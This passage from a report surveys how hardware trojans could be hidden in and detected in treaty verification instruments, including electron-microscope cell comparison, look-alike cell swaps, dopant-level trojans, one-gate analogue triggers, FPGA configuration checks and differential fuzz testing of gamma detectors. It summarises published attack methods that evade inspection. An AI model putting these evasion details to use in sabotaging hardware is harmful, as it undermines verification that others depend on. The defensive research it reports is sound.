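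Photographing a modern chip requires an electron microscope, because visible light cannot distinguish features a few tens of nanometres (nm) across. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.

Puschner and colleagues could skip most of this work because they already had the design file. A digital chip consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as a single logic gate. A chip factory offers a few hundred types, and the design file gives the type and position of every cell. The inspectors therefore only had to check that each cell on the chip matched the type listed for its position, without working out what the circuit did.

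To image the underside of the cells with a microscope, the team ground away most of the silicon under the circuit with a milling machine and etched away more with choline hydroxide. They left the wiring on the other side in place. The team took several thousand images, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

Software stitched the images into one large picture of each chip. Small stitching errors distorted the picture into a slight trapezoid. The team had to correct the perspective and flip the picture to line it up with the design file. The software could then cut out a separate image of every cell.

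The most useful features in these images were vias, the vertical metal connections between a cell and its wiring, which appeared as bright dots. Gaps between working cells contain filler cells, which have no logic and should have no vias. If the software found vias in a filler cell, it reported an added cell. To find replaced cells, it used one cell of each type as a reference and compared every other cell with the same label to it.

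### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

The researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Thorben Moos altered the design files instead. He had both the files and the chips, which he had designed during his doctoral research. The inspectors then had to find the differences between the two without knowing what or where they were. This is much the same task as finding changes a factory made to a chip whose design file is correct.

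Each chip came from a different generation of manufacturing technology, named after a feature size that shrinks from one generation to the next. Each had ten changes at random positions. (An early slide by Puschner and colleagues lists six added and four replaced cells per chip, but their results have four added and six replaced.)

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
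| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The total of 37 is correct. The inspectors found all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced ones, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. There were 517 false alarms, of which the three older chips produced only 157. Ruhr University Bochum gives a figure of 500 just after discussing the older chips, which could suggest that those chips produced them all.

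An inspector could check the 360 false alarms on the 28 nm chip in six hours, at a minute each. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms, and a single hair could cover a whole row of cells on that chip. The team expected better results with a clean room and a microscope designed for chips.

Forty changes are too few to give a precise detection rate. Finding all 30 on the three older chips is a strong result, but an inspection that misses nearly 10 percent of such changes on average would still have a 5 percent chance of finding all 30. The changes on the 28 nm chip included only six replaced cells.

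Inspectors would have more than one chance to find most trojans, however. The 64-bit trigger described earlier needs 63 logic gates, and finding any one of them would expose it. This kind of inspection looks very effective against a trojan of that size if the inspector can trust the chip's design file.

The images covered only the lowest part of the chip, so they would not have revealed a trojan that merely rerouted a wire in the metal layers above the cells. To rule that out, an inspector would have to strip and photograph those layers too.

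### The file that the inspectors trusted

All of these results depend on the design file containing no trojan. Puschner and colleagues assume this and that the danger comes from outsourced manufacturing and transport. If a trojan had entered the file through a dishonest employee, a purchased circuit block or compromised design software, the chip would have matched the file and the comparison would have missed the trojan.

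A company checking its supplier can meet that assumption more easily than a treaty monitor can, because the company knows its own design. If the host designed the chip, the monitor would have to get the file from the party it suspects, and the host could hand over a file that included the trojan. If the chip came from a shop, the manufacturer would probably not release the file to either government. The comparison works best for a chip that the parties designed together, if each has kept its own copy of the file since before the factory received it.

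Without a file, the monitor could carry out all five of Asadi's steps and then try to understand the circuit. This would be difficult for some chips even if nobody had tampered with them. Shakya, Shen and colleagues (2019) describe camouflaged cells, whose function an engineer cannot read from the images, so the recovered netlist has gaps. Designers use these cells to stop competitors copying their chips, but a treaty inspector would see such a gap as a possible hiding place.

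### Cells that look the same and work differently

The 2023 contest placed its changes at random, but a real attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the published images to find out how much difference that would make, and whether blurry images or the cells themselves caused the three misses.

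The researchers reduced each cell to the positions of its vias and combined 50 examples of each type to reduce the effect of dust and noise in any one image. They then scored pairs of cell types by the share of vias that lined up, with 1 meaning identical patterns. Two versions of an OR gate, for instance, had 12 of 16 vias in matching positions, a score of 0.75.

This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first team had missed. It also cut the false alarms for replaced cells on the 28 nm chip from 343 to 91. But on the 65 nm chip it raised more than 5,000 false alarms, because bright flaws in those images looked like vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods, since they fail for different reasons.

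Better analysis of the same images was therefore enough to find the missed cells. But some cell types with different functions are hard to tell apart. The 28 nm chip used five pairs with identical via patterns, the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the closest pair on the 65 nm chip scored 0.97. In most of these pairs, one cell's output is the opposite of the other's, so swapping them can reverse a decision in the circuit without moving a wire.

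Dorschel and colleagues worked out how an attacker could disable a security check in a processor by swapping two or three cells, but they did not manufacture the altered processor. Sharper images of this kind would not reveal the swap, because the vias are in the same places in the original and replacement cells. The researchers expect the problem to get worse as chips shrink.

Anyone who controls the design can fix this by setting the design software not to use any cell that looks like another. An attacker could still obtain those cells, but could not swap one in without it looking different from the original. Leaving out all five pairs enlarged the 28 nm processor design by only 0.013 percent and raised its power consumption by 0.022 percent. Treaty parties could require this when commissioning a chip, but with an off-the-shelf chip they would have to accept whatever cells the manufacturer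 had used.

### Changes in the silicon itself

An attacker can insert a trojan without adding or replacing any cells. Chip factories dope silicon, which means adding traces of other elements to control how each part of a transistor conducts electricity. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, showed that an attacker could change what a circuit does by changing only the doping. The metal wiring and the shapes of the transistors, which inspectors usually compare, stay the same.

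In one demonstration, altered doping left a random number generator with only 32 truly random bits in each output, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to search. The output still passed a standard set of statistical tests. In a second demonstration, on an encryption circuit, the change left the logic alone but altered the power consumption in a way that revealed the secret key.

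Becker and colleagues thought an attacker's hardest task would probably be understanding the chip's design and learning how its owner would test it. That is some reassurance to a company whose chips are made abroad, but less to a treaty monitor, because a host that helped design the instrument and negotiated the tests would know both.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues replied the following year in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014). They stripped a chip down to its contact layer, where metal plugs meet the transistors. Under an electron microscope, they could distinguish all four combinations of doping that the method relies on. An electron beam leaves charge on the surface, and the doping underneath affects how easily the charge drains away, so the contacts differ in brightness. An ion beam gave a less complete picture but could still detect the changes.

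The chip in that experiment used the same principle as the 2013 trojan, but to make the circuit hard to copy. The experiment was still a fair test of whether the doping is visible, but it distinguished types of doping, and a change in the amount might be harder to see.

Imaging the contact layer also takes longer. Sugawara and colleagues estimate that it requires up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer, so if a metal layer took 36 hours, the contact layer could take 24 days. Dorschel and colleagues expect difficulty getting images of even quality over a whole chip this way, although they think the technique could also separate some of the look-alike cells. An inspector can therefore detect a changed doping pattern, contrary to what the 2013 work seemed to suggest, but has to look for it specifically and spend the extra microscope time.

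### A trigger in a single gate

It is difficult for an attacker to build a sophisticated trigger out of doping changes. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) makes this point before presenting a trojan with the opposite strengths. Its trigger is an analogue circuit the size of one gate, whereas a digital trigger that counts events needs hundreds. Charge builds up in the circuit when a particular event happens often and leaks away when it does not.

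The researchers had a processor manufactured with the trojan inside. The trojan worked, and none of the ordinary programs they ran triggered it. Measuring the chip's power consumption did not reveal it either. The chip drew between 16.6 and 23.7 milliwatts when running ordinary programs, and its consumption stayed within that range when programs activated the trojan. One earlier detection method based on such measurements needs a trojan to make up at least 0.01 percent of the circuit, but this one is a tenth of that size, at one gate in 100,000.

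Yang and colleagues also doubted that anyone would find the gate with a microscope, because it looks almost the same as the others. This concern is reasonable when a person scans photographs for something odd, but less convincing when software checks every cell against a design file. A gate in what should be empty space has to connect to something, and the 2023 inspectors found all 16 of their added cells by looking for connections where there should have been none. The same method should find an analogue trigger, but they did not test it on one.

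Manufacturers test every chip, but hardly anyone can afford to take one apart, so Yang and colleagues designed their trojan to be much harder to detect by testing, even though this made it slightly easier to find with a microscope. If a treaty provided for destructive inspection, a careful host might prefer to alter the doping instead.

Their preferred defence was a trusted circuit that monitors the untrusted one while it runs and reports behaviour outside the specification. For a treaty instrument, the parties would have to agree on who supplies this circuit, although it could be much simpler than the chip it monitors.

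| Change | Cell images checked against an honest design file | Other inspection that may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Added logic cell | Found in all 16 cases | Rarely needed |
| Replaced cell that looks different | 21 of 24 found in 2023, all 24 in 2026 | Rarely needed |
| Replaced cell that looks the same | Missed | Doping-sensitive imaging, for some pairs |
| Rerouted wire | Missed | Imaging the metal layers |
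| Altered doping | Likely to be missed | Electron microscopy of the contact layer |
| One-gate analogue trigger | Should show as an added cell, but untested | Monitoring the chip while it runs |
| Trojan in the design file | Missed | Review of the design |

### X-rays that leave the chip in one piece

Every microscope method in the table destroys the chip, so the monitor can use it only on copies. X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle they could image the actual device that goes into use.

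Researchers in Switzerland have produced the sharpest images. *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (Fattaruso, Physics Today, 2024) reports that they mapped part of a chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nm. They used ptychography, which scans a fine X-ray beam across the sample and calculates an image from the way the X-rays scatter. Earlier ptychography work had reached about 15 nm, too coarse for the smallest transistors. The technique needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays.

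Collecting the data took 40 hours. At the group's rate of 14,000 volume elements a second, that is enough time to image a cube about 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) on a side. A square millimetre of chip contains 40,000 such cubes, and imaging them all would take about 180 years. A brighter beam could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, and the square millimetre would then take four and a half years.

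*High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2025) describes X-ray imaging as suitable for "fully intact" dies. A die is the bare piece of silicon without its package, so an inspector would still have to open the package first. Imaging a whole die at 4 nm resolution also takes much more work than imaging one small spot.

Other recent experiments have required more preparation than the word "non-destructive" suggests. *BeST* (2026), a paper from November, presents a new way to calculate three-dimensional images from X-ray data. The researchers tried it at a synchrotron in Hamburg on an ordinary commercial 40 nm microcontroller. They exposed the die, thinned it from the back and measured one selected region.

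An inspectorate could obtain a laboratory machine more easily than time at a synchrotron. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adapted an electron microscope so that its beam produced X-rays in a thin platinum film on the back of the chip (*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, 2026). They imaged about 1,200 cubic microns of a 130 nm chip at a resolution of 75 to 80 nm in just over ten hours. The same job had taken about 240 hours with their previous detector. Their analysis indicates that less than two hours would have given images of similar quality.

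That is fast progress, but the volume imaged is still tiny. At ten hours per 1,200 cubic microns, imaging a square millimetre of wiring as thick as the sample would take more than three years. At two hours, it would take between seven and eight months. The sample also could not have gone back into an instrument, because the researchers had ground it down to six layers of circuitry, 3.3 microns thick in all, and coated the back with platinum.

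Fonseca and colleagues note that commercial X-ray machines typically resolve details of 300 nm to 1 micron. Such a machine could reveal a second chip hidden in a package, or an extra wire on a circuit board, without opening anything, but it could not check the cells of a 28 nm chip. X-ray images mostly record differences in density, so at any of these resolutions they are unlikely to show a doping change, which consists of traces of other elements.

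### From 4,237 transistors to 80 billion

This matters less for a simple chip, and treaty parties can choose one. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. Its 4,237 transistors are all visible under an ordinary microscope because its features are about 8 microns across, nearly 300 times the nominal size on the 28 nm chip.

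Enthusiasts have already photographed the 6502 processor and drawn a complete circuit diagram from the pictures. Another project built a working copy out of separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that the 6502 is the best-understood processor at this level of detail. An inspector who opened one could compare it with a public diagram that neither party controls, which would avoid much of the problem of relying on a trusted file.

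Their prototype used an Apple IIe computer to compare the gamma rays from an object with those from a reference warhead, sorted into 12 energy bands. It could detect small differences in two to three minutes. Part of the argument for using the computer's 6502 processor is that nobody had thought of inspecting warheads with 6502s when the first ones left the factory, so nobody had a reason to plant a trojan for that purpose.

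This protects the parties only if the chip really is old. A company still makes the 6502, and a state could make a forgery. The original die measures 3.9 by 4.3 millimetres. According to EPFL's *X-ray world record*, advanced chips can hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so a modern die of the same size could hold an imitation 6502 and well over a billion other transistors. Anyone who opened the package would easily spot the forgery, but the parties would have to open some of the packages to check. They would also need to examine the rest of the instrument, including its memory, its high-voltage supply and the converter that turns detector pulses into numbers.

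A large AI accelerator, a chip built to train or run large AI models, has roughly 800 square millimetres of silicon. At EPFL's density, that is 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as in the 6502.

The 2023 contest allows a rough estimate of the work needed to inspect an 800-square-millimetre accelerator. Imaging 0.96 square millimetres of the 28 nm chip took 36 hours of microscope time. At the same rates per square millimetre, inspecting the accelerator would take one microscope about 3.4 years and produce some 300,000 false alarms. The accelerator also has smaller features than the 28 nm chip. Halving the width of each pixel to show them would quadruple the number of pixels and raise the time to roughly 14 years.

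A government could inspect 80 billion transistors in weeks if it bought a hundred microscopes, and better software would remove many of the false alarms. The harder problem is that the inspectors would need the manufacturer's complete design file and would have to trust it. A few people could check the 6502's whole diagram themselves, but a design with 80 billion transistors is too large for that, so the inspectors could at best confirm that the factory had built what the file described.

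### Tampering with a single resistor

Kowitt and colleagues avoided complex chips in their neutron counter, but they write that circuits made of separate parts are "not inherently immune to tampering or hardware Trojans".

A single altered part could compromise the counter. After each burst of neutrons, a capacitor charges at a steady rate, so its voltage serves as a clock. The circuit counts neutrons only while that voltage is between two levels. Neutrons of different energies arrive at different times, so the levels determine which energies it counts. Before the inspection, the parties set the levels by adjusting resistors while watching an oscilloscope, which they then disconnect. If one of those resistors changed value as it warmed up, the circuit could drift into counting neutrons of the wrong energies after the oscilloscope was disconnected.

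An inspector could catch this by testing the resistor at several temperatures. This is much easier than searching a processor, but someone has to think to do it. Kowitt and colleagues do not say how many components the parties should destroy or how often they should repeat the checks.

In this design, the host also protects itself by placing a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the neutron beam, so that the inspectors cannot work out the warhead's properties from the counts they see. The foil does not protect the monitor, which still depends on the 500 parts to count accurately.

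## Checking programmable chips and instruments against a trusted copy

A microscope can show that a factory built a chip as designed, but the people who designed or built it may have known it was meant for a treaty instrument. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) partly avoids this problem because the buyer loads its circuit after it leaves the factory. Sandia and Britain's AWE jointly studied how an inspector could come to trust such a chip.

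### A circuit that arrives after the chip

An FPGA contains many small logic blocks joined by wires and switches. The buyer loads a configuration file, or bitstream, whose bits determine what each block does and which wires connect.

One common block is a look-up table. A table with four inputs has 2^4 = 16 possible input combinations, so it takes up 16 bits of the file, one for each output. Suppose a detector should show a green light only if a container passes four tests. The designer sets the bit for "all four passed" to 1 and the other 15 to 0. Someone who changes one of those zeros to a 1 could make the light turn green for a container that fails the mass test and passes the other three. This one-bit change is a complete trojan and adds no parts that a microscope could find.

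In return, the foundry would find it hard to sabotage the treaty parties' circuit, because it makes the same FPGA for many customers. The Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks* mentions, for example, that AT&T relies on FPGAs in its 5G network. A foundry worker who wanted to force the green light on wouldn't know which lookup table would control it. The treaty parties could make sabotage even harder by arranging the circuit differently on each copy.

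This doesn't protect against a trojan that works with any circuit, such as a secret command that replaces the configuration. Some undisclosed functions are innocent. According to the Information Sciences Institute's *BRACE*, FPGA makers commonly include functions they don't reveal to users, for purposes such as self-testing, saving money and hiding design errors. The institute's tool checks configuration files for undocumented functions. Even the innocent ones would be awkward for a treaty inspector, because the agreed device should have no additional functions.

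### Custom chips, FPGAs and ordinary processors

*Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides from Sandia and AWE, compares FPGAs with custom chips and general-purpose processors by cost and by "extraneous functionality", meaning anything the chip can do that the instrument doesn't need. The FPGA is a compromise between the other two. A custom chip can leave out nearly everything unnecessary, but a small batch is expensive and its maker sees the whole circuit. A general-purpose processor is cheap but includes a great deal that a detector never uses.

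| | Custom chip | FPGA | General-purpose processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a small batch | High | Medium | Low |
| Unneeded functions | Fewest | Some | Most |
| Factory sees the treaty circuit or program | Yes | No | No |
| What the inspector must check | Chip and its design | Chip, configuration file and design software | Chip, program and compiler |

According to the slides, the inspector also has to establish that nothing alters the finished system while it is operating. This is hard to establish for an FPGA that loads its configuration every time it powers up, because each start gives a cheat another chance to substitute a different file. The programmable chip in the Los Alamos instrument loaded its configuration this way.

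*FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), the joint report by Sandia National Laboratories and AWE, focuses on equipment that the host provides and the inspector must authenticate. Its conclusions probably also apply when a host must certify an inspector's device. Brotz and Hymel's *Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems* (2016) proposes grouping the possible checks by purpose and assessing the value and cost of each for all three types of chip.

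In 2019 Brotz listed eight kinds of comparison for which inspectors could use tools. In the three that concerned FPGAs, the inspector would compare the engineers' description of the circuit with the agreed requirements, the netlist with that description, and the configuration file with the netlist.

### Exact and functional comparison

Brotz's framework, described earlier, uses two sorts of comparison. An exact comparison checks whether two things are identical, and suits a configuration file that the parties have already approved. They can compare the file with the approved copy bit by bit, or compare the hashes of the two, which are short numbers that almost certainly differ if the files differ by even one bit.

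In a functional comparison, the inspector checks whether two things that look different do the same job. A netlist and a circuit board layout will never match bit for bit, so the inspector has to work out what the layout does and look for anything extra. Brotz expects exact comparisons to leave much less doubt.

Checking a circuit board against its layout is harder than comparing it with another board, so it makes sense for the inspector to do it only once, on the first board. If that board passes, it becomes the reference copy for exact comparisons with later boards. A mistake in the first check carries over to every later comparison.

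*The Integrity of FPGA Designs* similarly points out that the usual check, a hash or checksum, covers only one part of integrity. It shows that a configuration file hasn't changed since the designer produced it. If the designer or the design software put a trojan in the file, the hash will still be correct.

An inspector also has to find out which file the chip is running, and a rigged chip might report the approved one. The Sandia National Laboratories patent *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification* (2019) describes a way to check a running FPGA without reading out its configuration. The designers include a verifier circuit in the approved file. The FPGA and an external device use a shared key to generate sequences of numbers, which should match as long as the approved configuration is running. How much this proves depends on how hard it is to move the verifier and its key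 into an altered configuration.

### Decoding the configuration file

In 2018, comparing a configuration file with a netlist looked close to hopeless. *F(PGA) Tour*, a Sandia talk from that year, recommends hiding sensitive information in FPGAs because outsiders find their files so hard to decode. Processor makers publish their instruction sets, but FPGA makers keep their file formats secret. An engineer studying a program can go straight to the interesting part and ignore most of the rest. In a configuration file, any bit could matter, and what the engineer learns about one FPGA model may not apply to the next.

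The speaker's design software took up 6.94 gigabytes and contained 27,526 files. An inspector who approved the netlist would still have to trust that software to turn it into a configuration file without adding anything. In slides for a US defence industry conference, Shanahan (2017) described such tools, commercial FPGA security and circuit blocks bought from other firms as "largely unverified".

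Later work closes much of the gap for FPGA models whose files the tools can read. *Assuring Netlist-to-Bitstream Equivalence using Physical Netlist Generation and Structural Comparison* (McKendrick, Faulkner and Goeders) proposes a method for proving that a configuration file does the same thing as the netlist behind it, to guard against attackers who corrupt the design software or the stored file. Graf (2025) presented commercial software for the same kind of check, which his company had previously approached through reverse engineering. The parties would still have to trust the checking software, though each could write its own, and the comparison would not detect a trojan in the silicon.

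### Measuring how good a comparison is

Brotz proposes rating functional comparisons by their sensitivity and specificity. He counts a match as a "positive" result, so sensitivity is the share of unaltered designs that the method accepts. Specificity is the share of altered designs that it rejects, so a missed trojan lowers specificity.

Suppose one laboratory prepares 100 circuit board layouts, of which 50 match their netlists and 50 have something added or removed. A second laboratory examines them without knowing which are which. If it accepts 48 of the 50 matching layouts, its sensitivity is 96 percent, and if it rejects 45 of the 50 altered ones, its specificity is 90 percent.

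Most real layouts will be unaltered, so even those figures would produce many false alarms. Among 1,000 layouts with ten altered ones, the second laboratory would reject nine of the ten and about 40 of the 990 unaltered ones. Fewer than one rejection in five would be a real alteration, so an inspector would need a slower second check before accusing anyone. The problem was larger in the 2023 microscope contest. Counted cell by cell, false alarms outnumbered real detections by 14 to one, despite a specificity of 92.5 percent and a sensitivity above 99.98 percent.

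Brotz suggests that one organisation develop the equipment and another test the inspection methods blind, which could be a project for two countries. He notes that the results may depend on how complex the designs are and what kind of changes the testers make.

### The same random settings, before and after

A finished detector is harder to compare with a reference than a file is, because radioactive decay is random and two measurements of the same source always differ, even when no one has tampered with the detector. In the 2024 experiment mentioned earlier, Vavrek and colleagues addressed this by adapting a software-testing method called differential fuzz testing. Ordinary fuzz testing, which dates from the late 1980s, feeds a program random inputs to see whether it crashes. Differential fuzz testing gives two programs the same random inputs and compares their outputs. Vavrek and colleagues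 applied it to one instrument at two different times.

The inspector starts with a detector that nobody has tampered with. They measure a source many times, using a secret list of random settings, and keep the results as a baseline. The host then takes the detector away to certify it, and the two sides carry out the inspection. As soon as the inspector gets the detector back, they repeat the measurements using the same list. They could also do this just before the inspection, in case altered software deletes itself afterwards.

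The researchers used a sodium iodide gamma-ray detector connected to a small computer to measure a caesium-137 source. They took 100 measurements of 30 seconds each, so one run lasted at least 50 minutes. For each measurement, they randomly set the length of the detector's electronic pulses between 0.75 and 2.0 microseconds and its amplification between 0.5 and 1.2 times normal. In the test of the time-based attack, they also set the clock to random times between 1 and 4 p.m.

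Each measurement produced a spectrum with 1,024 channels. To compare the new spectrum with the baseline one, the researchers calculated

χ²/ν = (1/J) × Σ (x − y)² / (x + y)

where x and y are the counts in the same channel of the two spectra, J is the number of channels, and the sum runs over all of them. If chance alone explains the differences, the result should be about 1. A channel that goes from 1,000 counts to 1,100 contributes 100²/2,100, or 4.8, which stands out. One that goes from 10 to 11 contributes 0.05, so a 10 percent change is invisible in a channel with few counts.

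| | Clock-triggered tampering | Count-correcting tampering |
|---|---|---|
| What the altered software did | Duplicated 10 percent of gamma rays between 2 and 3 p.m. | Added or dropped counts to approach an expected total |
| Alarm threshold | 2 | 4 |
| Measurements above the threshold | 38 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Repeat run without tampering | None above the threshold | Nearly all below it, with an apparent false alarm at the start |

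About a third of the random clock times should have fallen in the attacker's hour, so 38 alarms is close to the number expected if the method caught the tampering every time it was active. The second attack was detected when the total count changed under unusual settings. In one case, the attack removed 56 percent of the counts.

An ordinary functional test might have missed both, because it uses normal settings and accepts any reading within a tolerance. Checking the main program's hash would also have missed them, because the attackers left that program unchanged and replaced functions in numpy, a widely used software library, while the program was running. Fuzz testing exercises the libraries, firmware and electronics together, and the inspector can compare the spectrum at each unusual setting with the earlier one without knowing what the correct spectrum looks like.

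The results are encouraging but come from favourable conditions. Both runs took place in the same room within a few hours, whereas an inspector might have to compare measurements taken weeks apart in different countries. This type of detector drifts with temperature, and Vavrek and colleagues admit that they chose the thresholds somewhat ad hoc to allow for it. The tampering was also done entirely in software. A hardware trojan that had the same effect on the spectrum should set off the same alarms, but the experiment didn't include one.

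### Why a rare trigger still escapes

Fuzz testing catches a trojan only if one of the random settings activates it. The clock test worked because the attacker's hour made up a third of the times tested. If the inspector had chosen times at random from a whole year, 100 measurements would have had about a 1 percent chance of including that hour. The inspector can improve those odds by focusing on the hours when inspections take place, but has no similar way to narrow down a 64-bit code or a private radio signal. Fuzz testing would miss the trojan described earlier, which activates only when it detects weapons-grade material, for the same reason.

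Berkeley Lab's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering*, the project's web page, describes a more directed approach for software. The test program records which parts of the code each input reaches and uses this to choose further inputs. This can lead it toward a hidden branch much faster than choosing inputs at random, but a trojan in the silicon has no code for the program to track.

The method also needs a baseline recorded from a detector without a trojan. If the factory installed the trojan, or the host supplied the detector with one already in it, the baseline already includes the trojan's effects, and the second run will match it. Fuzz testing is therefore most useful to a monitor that supplies its own detector and worries about tampering while the host had it.

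Information barriers also make the comparison harder. A spectrum gives the inspector 1,024 numbers to compare, but a green light may stay green through a large change in the data. Treaty instruments tend to have few adjustable settings for security reasons, so the inspector also has less to vary. In a December 2025 study in *Science & Global Security*, Vavrek and colleagues present the technique as one of several tools for making cheating too difficult or expensive.

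### A second detector as the reference

An earlier baseline covers only the tests the inspector ran at the time. If the inspector later thinks of another way the host might have cheated, it is too late to test the untouched detector for it. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) therefore compares the suspect detector with a different one that could have stayed in the inspector's laboratory.

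The researchers used three sodium iodide detectors, two made by Harshaw and one by Bicron. One of the Harshaw detectors dated from 1985 or earlier. The altered software duplicated half of the gamma rays, but only on Sundays. The researchers varied the clock over a week.

The χ²/ν figure was about 0.6 when the researchers compared a detector with its own baseline, but typically between 3 and 15 when they compared two detectors, even with no tampering. This figure also changed with the pulse length. A fixed threshold no longer worked well, but when the researchers plotted the figure against pulse length, the Sunday measurements were clearly higher than the rest, even when the two detectors came from different manufacturers.

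The researchers recognised the pattern by eye and left automatic detection for later. They also tested a case that was easier to detect than the one in 2024. In a channel with 1,000 counts, duplicating half of them adds 100 to the sum, while duplicating a tenth adds 4.8. A host that stole only 10 percent of the material might therefore go unnoticed among the ordinary differences between detectors.

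The three detectors came from two makers, but all used the same model of readout electronics. A trojan is more likely to be in those electronics than in the sodium iodide crystals.

### Sandia's modular barrier

Sandia has tried to design instruments that are easier to check. Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020), in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, note that commercial detector electronics have become less suitable for treaties. Many run proprietary software on a powerful FPGA, and some now have smartphone connections and wireless data transfer.

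Their alternative is a chain of simple modules, such as a detector, an amplifier, a unit that sorts pulses into a spectrum, and a processor. Each module does one job, and data flows only forward. The processor receives the whole spectrum and might be able to identify plutonium from it, but it cannot send the amplifier a signal to change its behaviour. It could still report a false result. Polack and colleagues suggest that the two parties might supply alternating modules in the chain, so that each controls the inputs and outputs of the other's modules.

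Small modules also suit random testing, because the inspector can see each one's full output before the barrier reduces it to a light. At Sandia, Hurd and Ott (2014), in *FPGA Authentication*, had already used a small, inexpensive single-board computer to supply the input by imitating the pulses from two neutron detectors as a radioactive source moved past them. They could therefore test an FPGA without a source or real detectors, and simulate movements that would be difficult to arrange in a laboratory.

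An earlier Sandia "trusted processor" had served as the information barrier in two instruments. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) reports that a Russian nuclear weapons institute evaluated the Sandia device and used the experience to develop its own processor. The cooperation was useful, but it suggests that letting the other side examine a device may not be enough to make them adopt it.

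The newer barrier, described in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023), uses an FPGA instead of a microprocessor to reduce the extra functions that somebody could exploit. The same hardware is intended to work with many sensors, so that the parties don't have to certify and authenticate a new barrier for each measurement. This does save work, but a trojan in the shared hardware could then affect every measurement, and each new configuration file would still need checking.

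In the 2024 version that Brotz and colleagues proposed, the inspectors program hardware that the host built. This gives up part of the FPGA's original advantage, because the host knows exactly what the board is for and can study the configuration in advance. The inspectors could recover some of that advantage by randomly rearranging the approved circuit shortly before each inspection, but the host would then need a fast functional comparison to confirm that the new configuration file did the same job. *Progress Towards the Development of a Modular Reprogrammable Information Barrier* (Polack, Brotz and colleagues, 2024) presents further work on the project.

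Other researchers would rather avoid special digital hardware. Negus, Goss and colleagues (2024), also at Sandia, object in *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* that information barriers usually require custom hardware and limit how and where the parties can process data. Their software would still depend on a physical processor and its manufacturer. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes a measurement that protects the host's secrets without digital hardware. The parties would not have to authenticate such hardware, though they would still have to check the remaining equipment.

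## The US trusted foundry programme and the problem of whose factory to trust

Governments that worry about who made a chip can try to address the problem by choosing the factory. The United States has done this for its own weapons since 2004 through the Trusted Foundry programme, which accredits companies to make chips for the military. The programme works only because just one government needs to trust those companies.

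### What accreditation covers

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), which runs the programme, accredits brokers as well as companies for chip design, mask making, fabrication, packaging and testing. According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, trusted sources keep a chain of custody, prevent tampering, guard against interruptions in supply and protect the chips from reverse engineering. DMEA assesses the "integrity of the people and processes" involved. This assessment makes it harder for a dishonest employee to alter a mask or swap a chip during packaging, but it doesn't show that any particular chip is free of trojans.

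The department's rules require accredited suppliers only for chips designed or made specifically for military use. In the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), a workshop participant pointed out that the rules left out commercial parts, which made up most of the electronics in critical military systems. Applied to treaty monitoring, the same rules would cover a custom chip in a plutonium detector but not the commercial memory chip beside it.

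The Defense Science Board (2017), which advises the Department of Defense, calls trust based on a supplier's reputation the weakest kind of assurance, because it is not based on the part itself. Testing and analysis provide a stronger basis, as does designing a system so that one bad part cannot compromise it.

### The programme loses its main factory

Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, called for a trusted chip strategy in 2003, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The programme started the following year as a joint effort with the NSA, which had its own chip factory but decided against paying to modernise it. The government instead signed a ten-year contract with IBM.

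The government renewed that contract in 2014. Late that year, IBM announced it would sell its chip business to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company. The sale voided the security clearances of both IBM sites the programme used. GlobalFoundries promised to keep supplying the government until at least 2018. By March 2016 DMEA had accredited 71 suppliers, but they could not easily replace IBM's most advanced processes. A speaker from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told the National Academies workshop that "the trusted foundry era is over" for advanced chips.

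The Defense Science Board concluded in 2017 that a foundry owned by the Department of Defense was "not a feasible expense". The department bought less than 1 percent of the world's custom chips, far too few to keep a modern factory busy. The board also expected foreign ownership and commercial competition to make it harder for the department to impose restrictions on a factory's workers.

The board had seen incidents that may have been failed attempts to plant something in weapons through the supply chain. Its confirmed examples came from the commercial world. One was Volkswagen's "defeat device", in effect a hidden switch that the carmaker itself built into its cars to cheat on emissions tests.

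### Measured assurance of commercial chips

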